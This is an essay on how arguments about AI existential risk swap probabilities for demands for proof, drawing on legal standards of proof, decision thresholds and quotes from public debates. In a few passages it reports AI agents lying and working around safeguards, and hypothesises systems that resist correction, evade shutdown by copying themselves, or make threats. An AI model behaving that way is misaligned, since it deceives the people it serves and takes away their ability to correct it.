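# How debates about AI risk turn probabilities into demands for certainty

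## Probability, proof and the point at which to act

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) think future systems could cause a catastrophe, and they usually give a probability when they say so. One researcher might say 1% and another 60%. The informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is p(doom). Some people count only human extinction as an existential catastrophe, while others include a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some estimates cover the next twenty years, and others have no end date.

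People often respond to a number like that by arguing about proof. Sceptics ask for proof that the danger is real, and worried people ask for proof that the technology is safe. Neither request is silly, but each replaces the question of how probable the harm is with the question of whether anyone has proved danger or safety. That change can decide what happens next without anyone having argued about what should happen. Lawyers, statisticians and philosophers have long dealt with versions of this problem, mostly in connection with trials, drugs and pollution, and their vocabulary is useful here too.

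### Three questions about one risk

Suppose an engineer tells a town council that a bridge has a 10% chance of failing this winter. The council can ask how likely the failure is, how good the evidence is, and what to do about it. The answer to one of these questions doesn't necessarily settle the others, though people tend to treat them as a single question.

The 10% is a credence, a number from 0 to 1 for how probable a person thinks a claim is. Because a credence is one person's judgment, two competent engineers can look at the same bridge and hold different credences.

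The engineer could have reached the same 10% from national failure rates for old bridges or from a month spent inspecting this one with instruments. An engineer who has only the national rates should expect the estimate to change a lot after an inspection. How far it changes depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a certain kind of crack appears in 60% of the bridges that go on to fail and in 20% of those that don't. The ratio is 3, and finding the crack should raise the council's estimate from 10% to 25%. (Out of 1,000 such bridges, 100 will fail, of which 60 have the crack, and 900 won't, of which 180 have it, so 60 of the 240 cracked bridges will fail.) If the crack were equally common in both groups, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate should stay at 10%, however alarming the crack looked. Thin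 evidence is therefore a reason to expect an estimate to change, possibly upwards, rather than a reason to round it down to zero.

What the council should do also depends on how much each option would cost and how much good it would do. At 10%, a weight limit probably makes sense but demolition probably doesn't.

### How courts decide while unsure

A judge or jury has to find for one side rather than just give a probability, so legal systems have rules for deciding under doubt. The standard of proof is how strong the case for a claim must be before an institution treats it as established. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the case falls short of that standard. The default is what happens while nobody has met the burden. In a criminal trial the prosecution bears the burden, and by default the defendant goes free.

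American law has three main standards of proof, which the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about committing a man to a mental hospital against his will. In an ordinary dispute over money, the plaintiff need only show that the claim is more probable than not (a "preponderance of the evidence"), and the two sides share the risk of a mistake about equally. In a criminal case, the state must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so society takes "almost the entire risk of error upon itself". The intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, applies in cases such as fraud and deportation, where a wrong decision does more damage than the loss of money.

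Addington asked for the criminal standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and the Court refused. It agreed that he stood to lose more from a wrong commitment than the state did from a wrong release, so a preponderance of the evidence was too low a standard. But psychiatrists can rarely be certain that a person is ill and will be dangerous. If the state had to prove that beyond a reasonable doubt, it might never succeed, and people who badly needed treatment would go without it. The Court therefore chose an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence. It observed that criminal trials deal with "specific, knowable facts", such as whether the accused committed the act. Forecasting what an unbuilt technology will do is much more like the psychiatrist's problem.

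People often apply the criminal standard of proof where it doesn't belong. Schauer and Zeckhauser (1996), in *On the Degree of Confidence for Adverse Decisions*, start with a Vermont police officer whom a jury acquitted of harassing a colleague. The jury heard one complainant, and four more witnesses with similar stories never got to testify. The police department then gave the officer his job back, as if firing him required as much evidence as convicting him. They contrast this with an applicant for a teaching job who, on the school's information, has a 6% chance of being a sexual harasser of students. They think 6% is enough to reject the applicant if the school has other good applicants and can turn this one down privately.

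They don't recommend low thresholds everywhere. A public finding of misconduct stays on a person's record, and dismissal takes away a job that an employee has built a life around, so both call for more confidence than a quiet decision not to hire. They also describe a case in which most people would hesitate to act on a 6% chance that an applicant is a child molester. The applicant is named Ralph Bizzle, a court once convicted a teacher of that name of child molestation, and the country has 17 teachers named Ralph Bizzle. In the other 94% of cases, the applicant is completely innocent. When the 6% comes instead from reports of unusually frequent touching, an applicant who is mistakenly rejected probably still did something wrong.

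### The action threshold

Outside a courtroom, people can work out a standard of proof from the consequences of acting and of not acting, instead of having to pick one from a list. The result is the action threshold, the credence above which a given precaution is worth taking.

Let C be the cost of the precaution, which one pays whether or not the harm was coming. Let L be the loss if the harm happens, p the credence that it will, and r the share of the risk that the precaution removes. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pL. Taking the precaution costs C and leaves an expected loss of (1 − r)pL. The precaution is the cheaper choice when

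C + (1 − r)pL < pL

which simplifies to

**p > C / (rL)**

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and halves the risk of a 200-unit loss. It is worth taking if the probability of the loss without it is above 1 / (0.5 × 200), or 1%. Someone who puts that probability at 3% expects to lose 6 units by doing nothing and 4 by acting (1 for the precaution and 3 from the remaining risk), so they should act, even though they think there is a 97% chance that the loss would not happen anyway. Someone who puts it at 0.5% expects to lose 1 unit by doing nothing and 1.5 by acting, so they should not act.

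The formula doesn't favour precautions as such. If the same measure removed only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold would be 50%. If it halved the risk but cost 150 units, the threshold would come out at 150%, which means that no credence is high enough. Two people can therefore agree on a p(doom) of 10% and disagree completely about pausing AI development, because one of them thinks a pause would be ruinously expensive or would barely reduce the danger. That is a perfectly good position, and the person who holds it has no need to ask anybody for proof. (The formula also puts every cost on one scale and treats the choice as now or never, when waiting to learn more can have a value of its own.)

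One can also put the choice in terms of mistakes. A false alarm is acting against a harm that would not have come; call its cost F. A miss is failing to act against one that does; call its cost M. Each is the extra cost compared with having decided correctly. Acting carries an expected regret of (1 − p)F, and not acting one of pM. So it makes sense to act when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or

**p > F / (F + M)**

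This is the same rule in another form. In the example, a false alarm wastes 1 unit. If the harm is coming, doing nothing loses 200 units, while acting loses an expected 101 (1 for the action and 100 from the harm). A miss therefore loses an extra 99 units, and the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), which is again 1%.

The second form is also useful in reverse. Anyone who names a threshold t implies that a false alarm is t / (1 − t) times as bad as a miss. At 50% the two are equally bad, at 95% a false alarm is 19 times as bad, and at 99% it is 99 times as bad. Schauer and Zeckhauser do this calculation for criminal trials, where a false alarm means convicting an innocent person, and compare the result with the ratios that older jurists proposed. William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer gives a threshold of about 91%. Matthew Hale's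 ratio of 5 to 1 gives 83%, and Thomas Starkie's 99 to 1 gives 99%.

Judges don't agree on the numbers either. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York included a survey asking ten of its judges to put probabilities on the standards of proof they used. Nine gave a figure for reasonable doubt, and the tenth said he or she could not estimate one.

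| Standard | Schauer and Zeckhauser's figure | Range among the New York judges | How many times worse a false alarm is than a miss, at Schauer and Zeckhauser's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | 51% | 50% to 51% | about 1 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | about 75% | 60% to 75% | 3 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | about 95% | 76% to 95% | 19 |

The judge who put the standard of proof at 76% was in effect treating a wrongful conviction as about three times worse than a wrongful acquittal, and the judge who put it at 95% as 19 times worse, though both gave juries the same words. Some lawyers would rather not have the numbers at all. In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe argued that mathematical methods conflict too sharply with other values a trial has to serve for courts to use them generally. He may be right about trials, but a person can keep numbers from a jury and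 still want to know what trade-off a standard commits them to.

For a catastrophic risk, a miss can be far worse than a false alarm. In the example it is 99 times worse. Someone who wants 99% certainty before taking the precaution is treating the false alarm as 99 times worse than the miss, which gets the ratio wrong by a factor of nearly ten thousand. Hardly anyone would defend that weighting if they saw it written down, but it is easy to miss because "we should be sure before we act" sounds like ordinary prudence.

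### Inductive risk

Scientists face the same trade-off before any policymaker is involved. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that, because no amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong that is "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". A tester should want a great deal of confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient before passing it, but can pass a batch of belt buckles with less. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously considered the question in that form.

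Philosophers call this inductive risk, Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, showed how early in research it arises. Her main example is a study of dioxin, a pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists have read that study's slides of female rats' livers three times and counted a different number of tumours each time: for the original paper, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree and took a majority vote.

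A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless will miss some cancers, and the public may be exposed to too much dioxin. Calling them all cancerous will produce false alarms, and industry will pay for unnecessary rules. Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 reading. Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists would normally help, but here the livers from the higher doses showed other damage that identified them. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost roughly $3 million.

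The standard reply to Rudner is Jeffrey's (1956), that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses but should assign probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that to announce a probability of p is already to accept the hypothesis that the probability is p. That doesn't seem to follow, since a person can report a credence without vouching for it as an established fact. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Rudner's defenders, including Douglas, have never refuted Jeffrey. Douglas's slides are a harder case for Jeffrey than Rudner's argument, because someone had to classify the borderline livers before there was any cancer rate to report. The pathologists could in principle have given a probability for every slide, but they voted on the classifications instead. Jeffrey and Rudner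 do agree that a probability alone doesn't determine whether to act, which is the point that matters most for policy.

### What the default does

Freudenburg's *SCAMming environmental policy* compares two decisions that the US government announced on December 21 and 22, 2004. On the first day, a federal task force recommended that importing prescription drugs from Canada stay illegal because it "could not be sure" that the drugs would be safe. The next day, in his telling, the Forest Service could not be sure that logging would be bad for the environment, and it dropped the requirement for environmental impact statements in its forest plans. Doubt about harm kept drug imports illegal but loosened the controls on logging. Freudenburg, who believed that industries deliberately exploit such doubt, concluded that outcomes often depend more on how an agency handles uncertainty than on what it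 knows.

The drug decision fits his description well. The *Report on Prescription Drug Importation* (2004), from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), explains that a 2003 law would permit imports from Canada only if the health secretary certified that they posed "no additional risk" to public health and would save consumers a significant amount of money. Imports therefore stayed illegal if the secretary could not certify this, even if nobody had shown that Canadian drugs were dangerous. Ten months earlier, HHS (2004) had quoted him as saying "we currently cannot guarantee the safety of these medicines". Safety was not the only obstacle, since the task force also expected the savings to be small, as Fox News' *Bush officials thumbs down to drug imports* reported. The default also applied more in law than in practice, since HHS counted nearly five million shipments of prescription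 drugs entering from Canada in 2003.

The forest decision is a less tidy example because U.S. Forest Service officials claimed to know something. At the *USDA Forest Service Tele-News briefing* (2004), they said that a plan which only sets goals for a forest has no environmental effect, so an impact statement would have nothing to study. Individual projects such as logging would still go through formal analysis, as the reporter Barnard noted when the agency later ended the statements for forest plans altogether. The officials were not pleading ignorance about logging, so "could not be sure" is Freudenburg's gloss. He is right, however, that the default changed. Since 1979 planners had needed an impact statement before they could adopt a plan. The new rule let them adopt one without it, and anybody worried about logging had to wait and contest it project by project. The rule also dropped a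 1982 requirement to maintain viable populations of fish and wildlife, according to Media Matters' *Cable and network news overlooked Bush's environment rule changes* (2004). In March 2007 a federal court blocked the rule until the government took further steps to comply with environmental and procedural law, which put an older rule back in force.

### The switch from probability to proof

When an argument about AI risk changes from probability to proof, the parties stop asking whether a credence is above the action threshold for some precaution and start asking whether somebody has met a standard of proof. Usually nobody says which standard applies or why.

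Replacing a probability with a demand for certainty can work against the people who warn about AI risk. Suppose a researcher says there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and asks for mandatory safety testing, and an opponent answers that nobody has proved AI will cause a catastrophe. The answer is true, but it doesn't contradict the researcher. If the government then does nothing for that reason, the opponent has set the action threshold for safety testing near 100% without addressing what testing costs.

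Demands for proof can also be made of developers. A company puts the risk from its new system at 1%, and a critic answers that it must prove the system safe before releasing it. If "prove" means 99% confidence, the critic has set the action threshold at 1%. That may be reasonable if, as in the worked example, a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. It would be far too strict for a system that could do little damage and a great deal of good. A demand for proof from either side is fair if the person making it would stand by the ratio of harms it implies.

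The argument from ignorance is closely related to the switch. Someone who makes it infers that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or the reverse. Demanding proof changes what it takes to act, whereas an argument from ignorance changes the credence, often on no evidence. Someone could make this mistake with the dioxin study in Douglas's example, which had only 50 rats at each dose and so could not have detected a one-percentage-point rise in cancer. Its failure to find one at the lowest dose was about as probable whether or not the rise was there, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1 and the result provided almost no evidence about an effect of that size.

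When "proof" means certainty, demanding it sets the threshold for action at 0% or 100%, which can't be justified however much worse it is to err in one direction than the other. The court in *Fatico* pointed out that if a criminal conviction required 100% certainty, nobody would be convicted, however guilty. Similarly, a regulator who insisted on certainty that a technology was safe would never approve one.

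## Arguments that ask those who warn for proof

People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe rarely ask for certainty explicitly. They say that there is no evidence, that the idea is speculative, or that experts disagree. These objections can be good points about how probable the harm is, but they can also put the burden of proof on the people who warn, without any explanation of why it belongs there.

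The clearest examples come from 2023, when the success of the chatbot ChatGPT turned a specialist debate into a public one. They show that well-known people have argued this way. Because they were chosen for clarity, they can't show how often sceptics in general do so, which would require counting the arguments in a representative sample of articles and speeches.

### "There is no evidence"

In June 2023 Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, gave an interview before a public debate in Toronto. The interviewer raised the worry that people will hand one decision after another to machines until humans no longer run anything. According to The Hub's transcript (2023), she answered that she didn't expect AI to become capable and autonomous enough for this in the near future, and added, "I just don't see any evidence for that." The worry was about machines that nobody had built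 yet, but much of what she said was about existing ones, which she said have no desires. Whether her remark should lower anyone's credence depends on what evidence would have existed by 2023 if the worry were right.

"No evidence" can also mean two things. In *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* (2026), a sceptic complains that recent forecasts of human-level AI share a "thorough lack of any evidence". When readers objected, the writer explained that evidence here meant "rigorous, scientific evidence", as opposed to intuitions and anecdotes. Most people who hear that there is no evidence will think that nothing points to the danger, but the writer meant that what points to it falls short of a standard of proof. One commenter agreed that the forecasts hadn't met a high burden of proof, but didn't see why they had to.

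Bayes' rule shows how much an absence of evidence should count. Suppose someone puts the chance that a danger is real at 10%, and a real danger would have had a 20% chance of producing a certain warning sign by now. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the sign never appears when there is no danger. Out of 1,000 cases, the danger is real in 100, and the sign is absent in 80 of those and in all of the other 900. So the danger is real in 80 of the 980 cases without the sign, and the estimate should fall from 10% to about 8%. If a real danger would have produced the sign 80% of the time, the sign would be absent in only 20 of the 100 dangerous cases, and the estimate should fall to 20 in 920, or about 2%.

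With p for the starting credence and s for the chance that a real danger would have shown the sign, the new credence is

**p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)**

This assumes that somebody would have noticed the sign. If there was only an even chance of that, the silence counts for much less.

| Chance that a real danger would have shown the sign | New credence if someone was sure to notice it | New credence if there was a 50% chance of noticing it |
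|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 2.2% | 6.3% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Even 2% is above the 1% action threshold in the earlier worked example. For the absence of the sign to lower a 10% credence below 1%, the sign would have to appear in more than 91% of cases where the danger is real. So "there is no evidence" can be true and relevant without being a reason to do nothing.

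The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford have turned this sort of reasoning into a general account of the argument from ignorance. Logic textbooks have called it a fallacy since John Locke, although, as Bayindir and colleagues point out, scientists draw conclusions from negative results all the time. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argues that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. "This drug is safe, because fifty trials found no side effects" has the same form as "ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't", but it is a stronger argument. Fifty trials would probably have turned up a serious side effect, whereas nobody could have disproved ghosts even if there are none, and ghosts were improbable to begin with. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) makes the general point that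 the strength of such an argument depends on its content.

It also matters whether the record is complete. Hahn and colleagues studied this using faint praise. If a referee writes only that James is always punctual and polite, the reader thinks less of him, because the referee would have included anything better. They use the term epistemic closure for roughly whether everything relevant would be on the record by now. A timetable is close to complete, so a train that isn't in it probably doesn't run. Research on AI is much less complete. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, thinks the field is changing far faster than anyone can build a well-grounded scientific picture of it.

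"No evidence" is therefore a fair reply when the person giving it can name a warning sign, explain why a real danger would probably have produced it, and show that people looked for it. The best answer is to ask for those details. People who worry about AI have to accept the same terms, but if a sign's absence should reassure them, its appearance should alarm everyone else. Cotra, who is very worried herself, cites thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards to finish a task. How alarming this is depends on the likelihood ratio. If such behaviour had a 90% chance of appearing if a catastrophe were coming and a 60% chance if it weren't, the ratio would be 1.5, and a 10% credence should rise to about 14%. The 90% and 60% are invented, and the real dispute is about what those figures should be.

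### "It is speculative"

On June 6, 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a defence of AI called *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen Horowitz, 2023). In it he asks the people who fear extinction: "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asks how anyone would know that they were getting into a danger zone. These are good questions. The only answer he reports getting is "You can't prove it won't happen!", which is a bad answer if it is all they told him. He then calls their position "non-scientific" and a "conspiracy theory about math and code", and says he will question their motives.

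Mitchell put the complaint more mildly in a 2024 interview that Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote. She called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". The first half of that is a credence and the second half is a comment on the evidence, and she would need separate reasons for each. A claim can be speculative and probable. Cotra's example is the chemist Svante Arrhenius, who estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. (It is also an example picked with hindsight. Plenty of other speculation from the 1890s was wrong, and nobody remembers it.)

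The objection that extinction forecasts can't be falsified is partly right. If someone gives extinction a 10% chance and it doesn't happen, they haven't been refuted, and if it does happen, nobody will be left to assess the forecast. The same problem applies to any probability for a one-off event, including a very low one. But parts of the argument for extinction can be proved wrong. Cotra recalls that people used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet, or let them run without a human checking each step. People have since done all three, so a sceptic who predicted otherwise would have been wrong.

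The reassuring view is also a forecast. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who argued alongside Mitchell in Toronto, told The Hub that if people can't make advanced AI safe "we're just not going to build it". He had a design for safe AI, but because nobody had built it, he conceded that "we don't know if it works". He did make one prediction that can be checked by a set date, betting in June 2023 that more controllable systems would replace language models of the ChatGPT type within five years.

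Asking for a testable claim is fair when someone wants an expensive measure and won't name anything that would change their mind. The best answer is for the person giving the warning to write down in advance which observations would raise or lower their estimate of the risk, and to ask the sceptic to do the same. The if-then commitment is a practical form of Andreessen's danger-zone question, in which a company or government promises to take a stated measure if a stated sign of danger appears.

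### "Nobody can predict this"

The economist Tyler Cowen doesn't ask for better evidence, because he thinks there can't be any. *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023; first posted on March 27 as *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*) argues that nobody can foresee what AI will bring, just as nobody at the beginning of the printing press or of fossil fuels had much idea of what they would bring. Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism", on which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He also thinks clever people become frightened because it's easier to imagine how things get destroyed than how they hang together, so the longer they reason about the far future, the more pessimistic they get. He calls existential risk "a distant possibility, just like every other future", and writes that "we should take the plunge".

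The blogger Scott Alexander (2023) named this pattern the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Marginal Revolution, Cowen's blog). He summarizes it as arguing that because the situation is completely uncertain, it'll be fine. He then tries three versions of the argument, looking for one that works.

Cowen might mean that things almost never kill humanity, so we should start from a very low base rate. Alexander replies that the base rate depends on what we count. Out of roughly a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none has killed everyone. But a more intelligent human-like species has arisen from an older one about a dozen times, and by his account the older one died out every time. The palaeontology is loose, but the example still shows that choosing one comparison over the other requires an argument.

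Or Cowen might mean that extinction is only one of very many possible futures. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. The aliens might want to study us, convert us, buy uranium or settle on Venus, and one could list a hundred such possibilities, with "they kill everyone" as a single entry. Nobody would conclude that the risk is 1%, because the entries aren't equally probable and their number depends on how finely one divides them. Extinction could itself be divided into a hundred entries. If there are 100 equally probable futures and 20 of them end with everyone dead for different reasons, each specific scenario has a 1% chance, as Cowen wants, but the chance of extinction is 20%.

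The last version of the argument is that anything nobody can prove has a probability of zero. Alexander's counterexample is the early worry that the new coronavirus could spread between people. As he tells it, doctors found that nobody had done a study, announced that there was no evidence, and assumed the virus couldn't spread, as if that claim needed no evidence. The study was about as likely to be missing whether or not the virus could spread, so its absence shouldn't have changed anyone's estimate.

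Alexander's own rule for total ignorance is to assign 50%, which has the same defect as counting futures. Someone who knows nothing would have to give 50% each to "AI kills everyone with a virus", "AI kills everyone with drones" and "AI kills everyone some other way", but only one of these can happen, so the numbers can't all be right. He doesn't rely on the rule for AI. He estimates 33%, which he says comes from thinking about the question a lot, and he asks Cowen for a number in return.

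Cowen's essay as a whole arguably commits the fallacy only in part, because he never writes that things will be fine.

He expects a lot of harmful disruption but thinks the good will outweigh it, and he supports AI safety work and has funded some. His main reason for going ahead is that the quiet period Americans grew up in is ending anyway, and if they wait, they may get a "more Chinese" version of the same problem. This argument is about the downsides of a pause and how little it would achieve. Someone could accept it with a p(doom) of 33%, and Alexander doesn't answer it.

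Alexander has the better argument about the probability itself. Agnosticism doesn't justify confidence that the risk is "distant", or Cowen's confidence in "immense benefits". Deep uncertainty doesn't make the probability low, either. Someone who finds risks of 1% and 40% equally plausible should act on about 20%. In a comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*, a reader who is optimistic about AI adds that engineers can predict that a certain design of nuclear plant might melt down, even though nobody can predict what nuclear power will do to society. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* makes Cowen's argument more explicitly. It classes questions that reach more than a decade ahead and rest on several assumptions as unknowable, and proposes "setting aside" existential risk to work on near-term harms, which in practice treats an unknown probability as zero.

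Unpredictability is a fair objection to a detailed story about 2060 or to a p(doom) given to a decimal place. The best answer is to ask the objector for a range of probabilities and what they would do at each end.

### "Show us how it would happen"

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, made more effort than most sceptics to understand the warnings. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter from June 2023, he admits that he can't see how AI could lead to human extinction and promises to talk to people who can. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he reports that they told him about bioweapons and about an AI system wiping people out inadvertently, as people have wiped out other species. He found the arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they boiled down to "it could happen". He writes that he can't prove it won't, any more than he can prove that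 radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us. By the end of October, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023), he was calling the talk of an existential threat vastly exaggerated.

Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, described a general mechanism to The Hub. He said that an agent with almost any goal does better if it survives and controls its surroundings, and that people are bad at specifying exactly what they want a machine to do. A capable enough system could therefore resist the people who try to correct it. Ng wanted a more specific account of how an actual system could kill everyone.

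Each detail added to a scenario makes it more vivid but less probable. If a scenario has five steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole has a 33% chance, and with ten steps it's 11%. People who do write out the details then meet the opposite complaint. The Finnish sceptic dismisses *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, as a science fiction story resting on faulty models. Neither Ng nor the Finnish writer is being inconsistent, but their objections together leave a worried person with no acceptable level of detail.

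LeCun told The Hub that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking in 1930 how to make turbojets safe, before anyone had built one. He may be right. By the same reasoning, nobody in 1930 could have described exactly how a turbojet would fail, but that was no reason to conclude that turbojets wouldn't fail.

Ng's request is strongest when people are deciding what to do. How probable a danger must be to justify a precaution depends partly on how much of the risk the precaution removes, which is hard to estimate when nobody can describe the danger. Screening orders for synthetic DNA might help against an engineered virus but do nothing about an AI system that resists correction. The best reply to Ng is to describe several routes to disaster, give one probability for all of them together, and explain which precaution is meant to block each route.

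### "The experts disagree"

In his June letter, Ng passes on the computer scientist Chris Manning's remark that a large, quiet majority of the AI community doesn't share the views of the loud people worried about extinction. The Finnish sceptic advises laypeople to be strongly sceptical of any predictive model that lacks academic consensus. Both are sensible replies to someone who claims the matter is settled, but they are weaker against someone who puts the risk at 10%, because widespread disagreement is roughly what one would expect about a 10% risk that nobody can measure.

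An outsider who can't tell which experts are right still has to estimate the risk. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, summarises the positions of the four speakers in Toronto. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, put the existential risk above 10%. LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping us out, which Tegmark gave as one in 100 million. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that LeCun is right and a 10% chance that Tegmark is should put the risk at a little over 1%. To get close to one in 100 million, they'd have to be almost certain that Tegmark is wrong, and disagreement among experts can't justify that certainty.

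Swoboda and colleagues draw a gloomier lesson. They argue that LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, assess the risk so differently that at least one set of leading experts must be "fundamentally" wrong, and they question how well a species in that position can manage the danger. That seems fair, but it doesn't show which experts are wrong. It's more useful to find out why they disagree. LeCun told The Hub that Hinton had recently cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from 50 or 100 years to perhaps 20. LeCun himself disagreed because he doesn't believe that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. A layperson can read the arguments on that question and form a view, which is better than counting the experts on each side.

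### "They said that last time"

Ng also recalls that Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking warned of existential risk about ten years earlier, when deep learning was taking off, and says the new wave of fear feels similar. He says Andreessen makes a sound argument that every new technology sets off a moral panic, and points to a website full of old ones, including the fear that elevators would cause brain fever. Because the website collects only false alarms, it can't show what fraction of warnings are false. Ng does note one difference this time, that prominent scientists share the fear.

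A warning with a date is easier to check. Tegmark told The Hub in June 2023 that many people expected superhuman intelligence within two years, or even one. It hadn't arrived by June 2025, so those people were wrong about the timing, which is a reason to trust their dates less. But the missed date is hardly evidence about whether such a system would be dangerous. It's also no evidence against Bengio, who told the same interviewer that he didn't know when it would happen and would worry even if it took 20 years.

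How much a period without catastrophe should count against a forecast depends on how much of the forecast's probability fell within that period. If someone spreads a 10% chance of catastrophe evenly over 20 years, then after five years without one, they should put the chance for the remaining 15 at 7.7%. Suppose one forecaster gave a 90% chance of catastrophe by a date that has now passed, and another gave 10%. Someone who had trusted them equally should now give the first only a 10% chance of having been the better guide. So a missed date is a fair objection to a forecaster who was confident about it. The best reply is to point to the whole forecast, but this is a poor reply if the forecaster keeps moving the date without becoming less confident.

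### Replying to a certainty that nobody stated

Cowen calls the case he opposes "the argument that destruction is imminent". EconTalk's summary of its interview *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes him as worried about people who would give the state more power "in the name of reducing a risk that is far from certain". But Alexander, who puts the risk at 33%, also thinks it is far from certain. When "there is a one in three chance" is restated as "it's going to happen", the sceptic only has to show that it might not happen, which both sides already accept.

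LeCun did something similar when he dismissed as science fiction the idea that people will "turn on a machine one day" and find it instantly far more intelligent than humans. Some people do expect a jump like that, but Bengio's argument in the same set of interviews doesn't depend on one. Alexander also overstated the view he was criticizing, since "therefore, it'll be fine" is firmer than anything in Cowen's essay.

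Demanding proof is fair when someone has claimed certainty, as a few people have. Otherwise, the best answer is to repeat the stated probability and ask whether the objection still applies to it.

### A motion with two possible answers

The wording of a debate motion can make the same substitution before anyone has spoken. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the motion at the Toronto event on June 22, 2023, as "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Tegmark spoke for it, and LeCun and Mitchell spoke against. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, told Mitchell beforehand that the organisers had purposely set "a high bar", meaning that the harm had to be the end of civilisation or a setback from which it could never recover. This set a threshold for the size of the harm but not for its probability. Someone who put the probability at 3% could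 vote yes, because a 3% chance of losing civilisation is a serious threat, or no, because civilisation will probably be all right.

The motion also hid what the speakers disagreed about. Bengio didn't think that GPT-4, the leading model at the time, was dangerous by itself. LeCun told The Hub that such language models would be "intrinsically unsafe" if scaling them up led to human-level intelligence, which he didn't expect. They disagreed largely about whether engineers would find something safer in time and whether companies would hold back if engineers didn't. LeCun thought they would, so he saw no existential threat. Bengio thought that people had to recognise the threat in order to deal with it.

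Before the debate, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against. Afterwards, 64% voted for it and 36% against. Munk Debates declared the sceptics the winners because of this shift, although almost two-thirds of the audience still voted that AI is an existential threat. Von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, reports that the voting system broke down at the end and the organisers collected the final votes by email. Nobody has said how many people replied, so the three-point change may well be noise.

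Von Wendt's summary of the debate first gave Bengio's probability of existential risk as 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments, saying that the figure was for superhuman AI arriving at all and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. A better motion would state a probability and a date, or propose a policy. With a motion such as "There is at least a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100", the speakers would have had to discuss the same claim.

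### Sceptical arguments that don't need proof

Some sceptics argue about what to do, and their arguments don't depend on the danger being unproven. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three such arguments from the popular press. One is that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and loss of privacy. If so, worrying about extinction itself does harm, which raises the action threshold. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for this argument. Interest in AI ethics, measured by search trends and funding, has held steady or grown, and California passed laws on deepfakes while its governor vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk. They allow that there are some trade-offs. They also write that there is "no evidence" that talk of existential risk caused the boom in AI investment, though as with any such claim, one should ask whether anybody has looked.

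Another argument is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless or malicious, so we should work on that. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we may have to study the extreme scenarios anyway to know which kinds of carelessness matter most. The third argument is that humanity will have many chances to stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one", and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the machines off. (By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, mostly from misuse.) Swoboda and colleagues think a superintelligent system would foresee attempts to shut it down, copy itself elsewhere and make threats. That follows fairly easily from defining superintelligence as far exceeding people at almost everything, but it won't persuade anyone who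 doubts such a system will exist. Their stronger point is about earlier chances to stop, since no AI company paused when an open letter in 2023 asked them to do so for six months.

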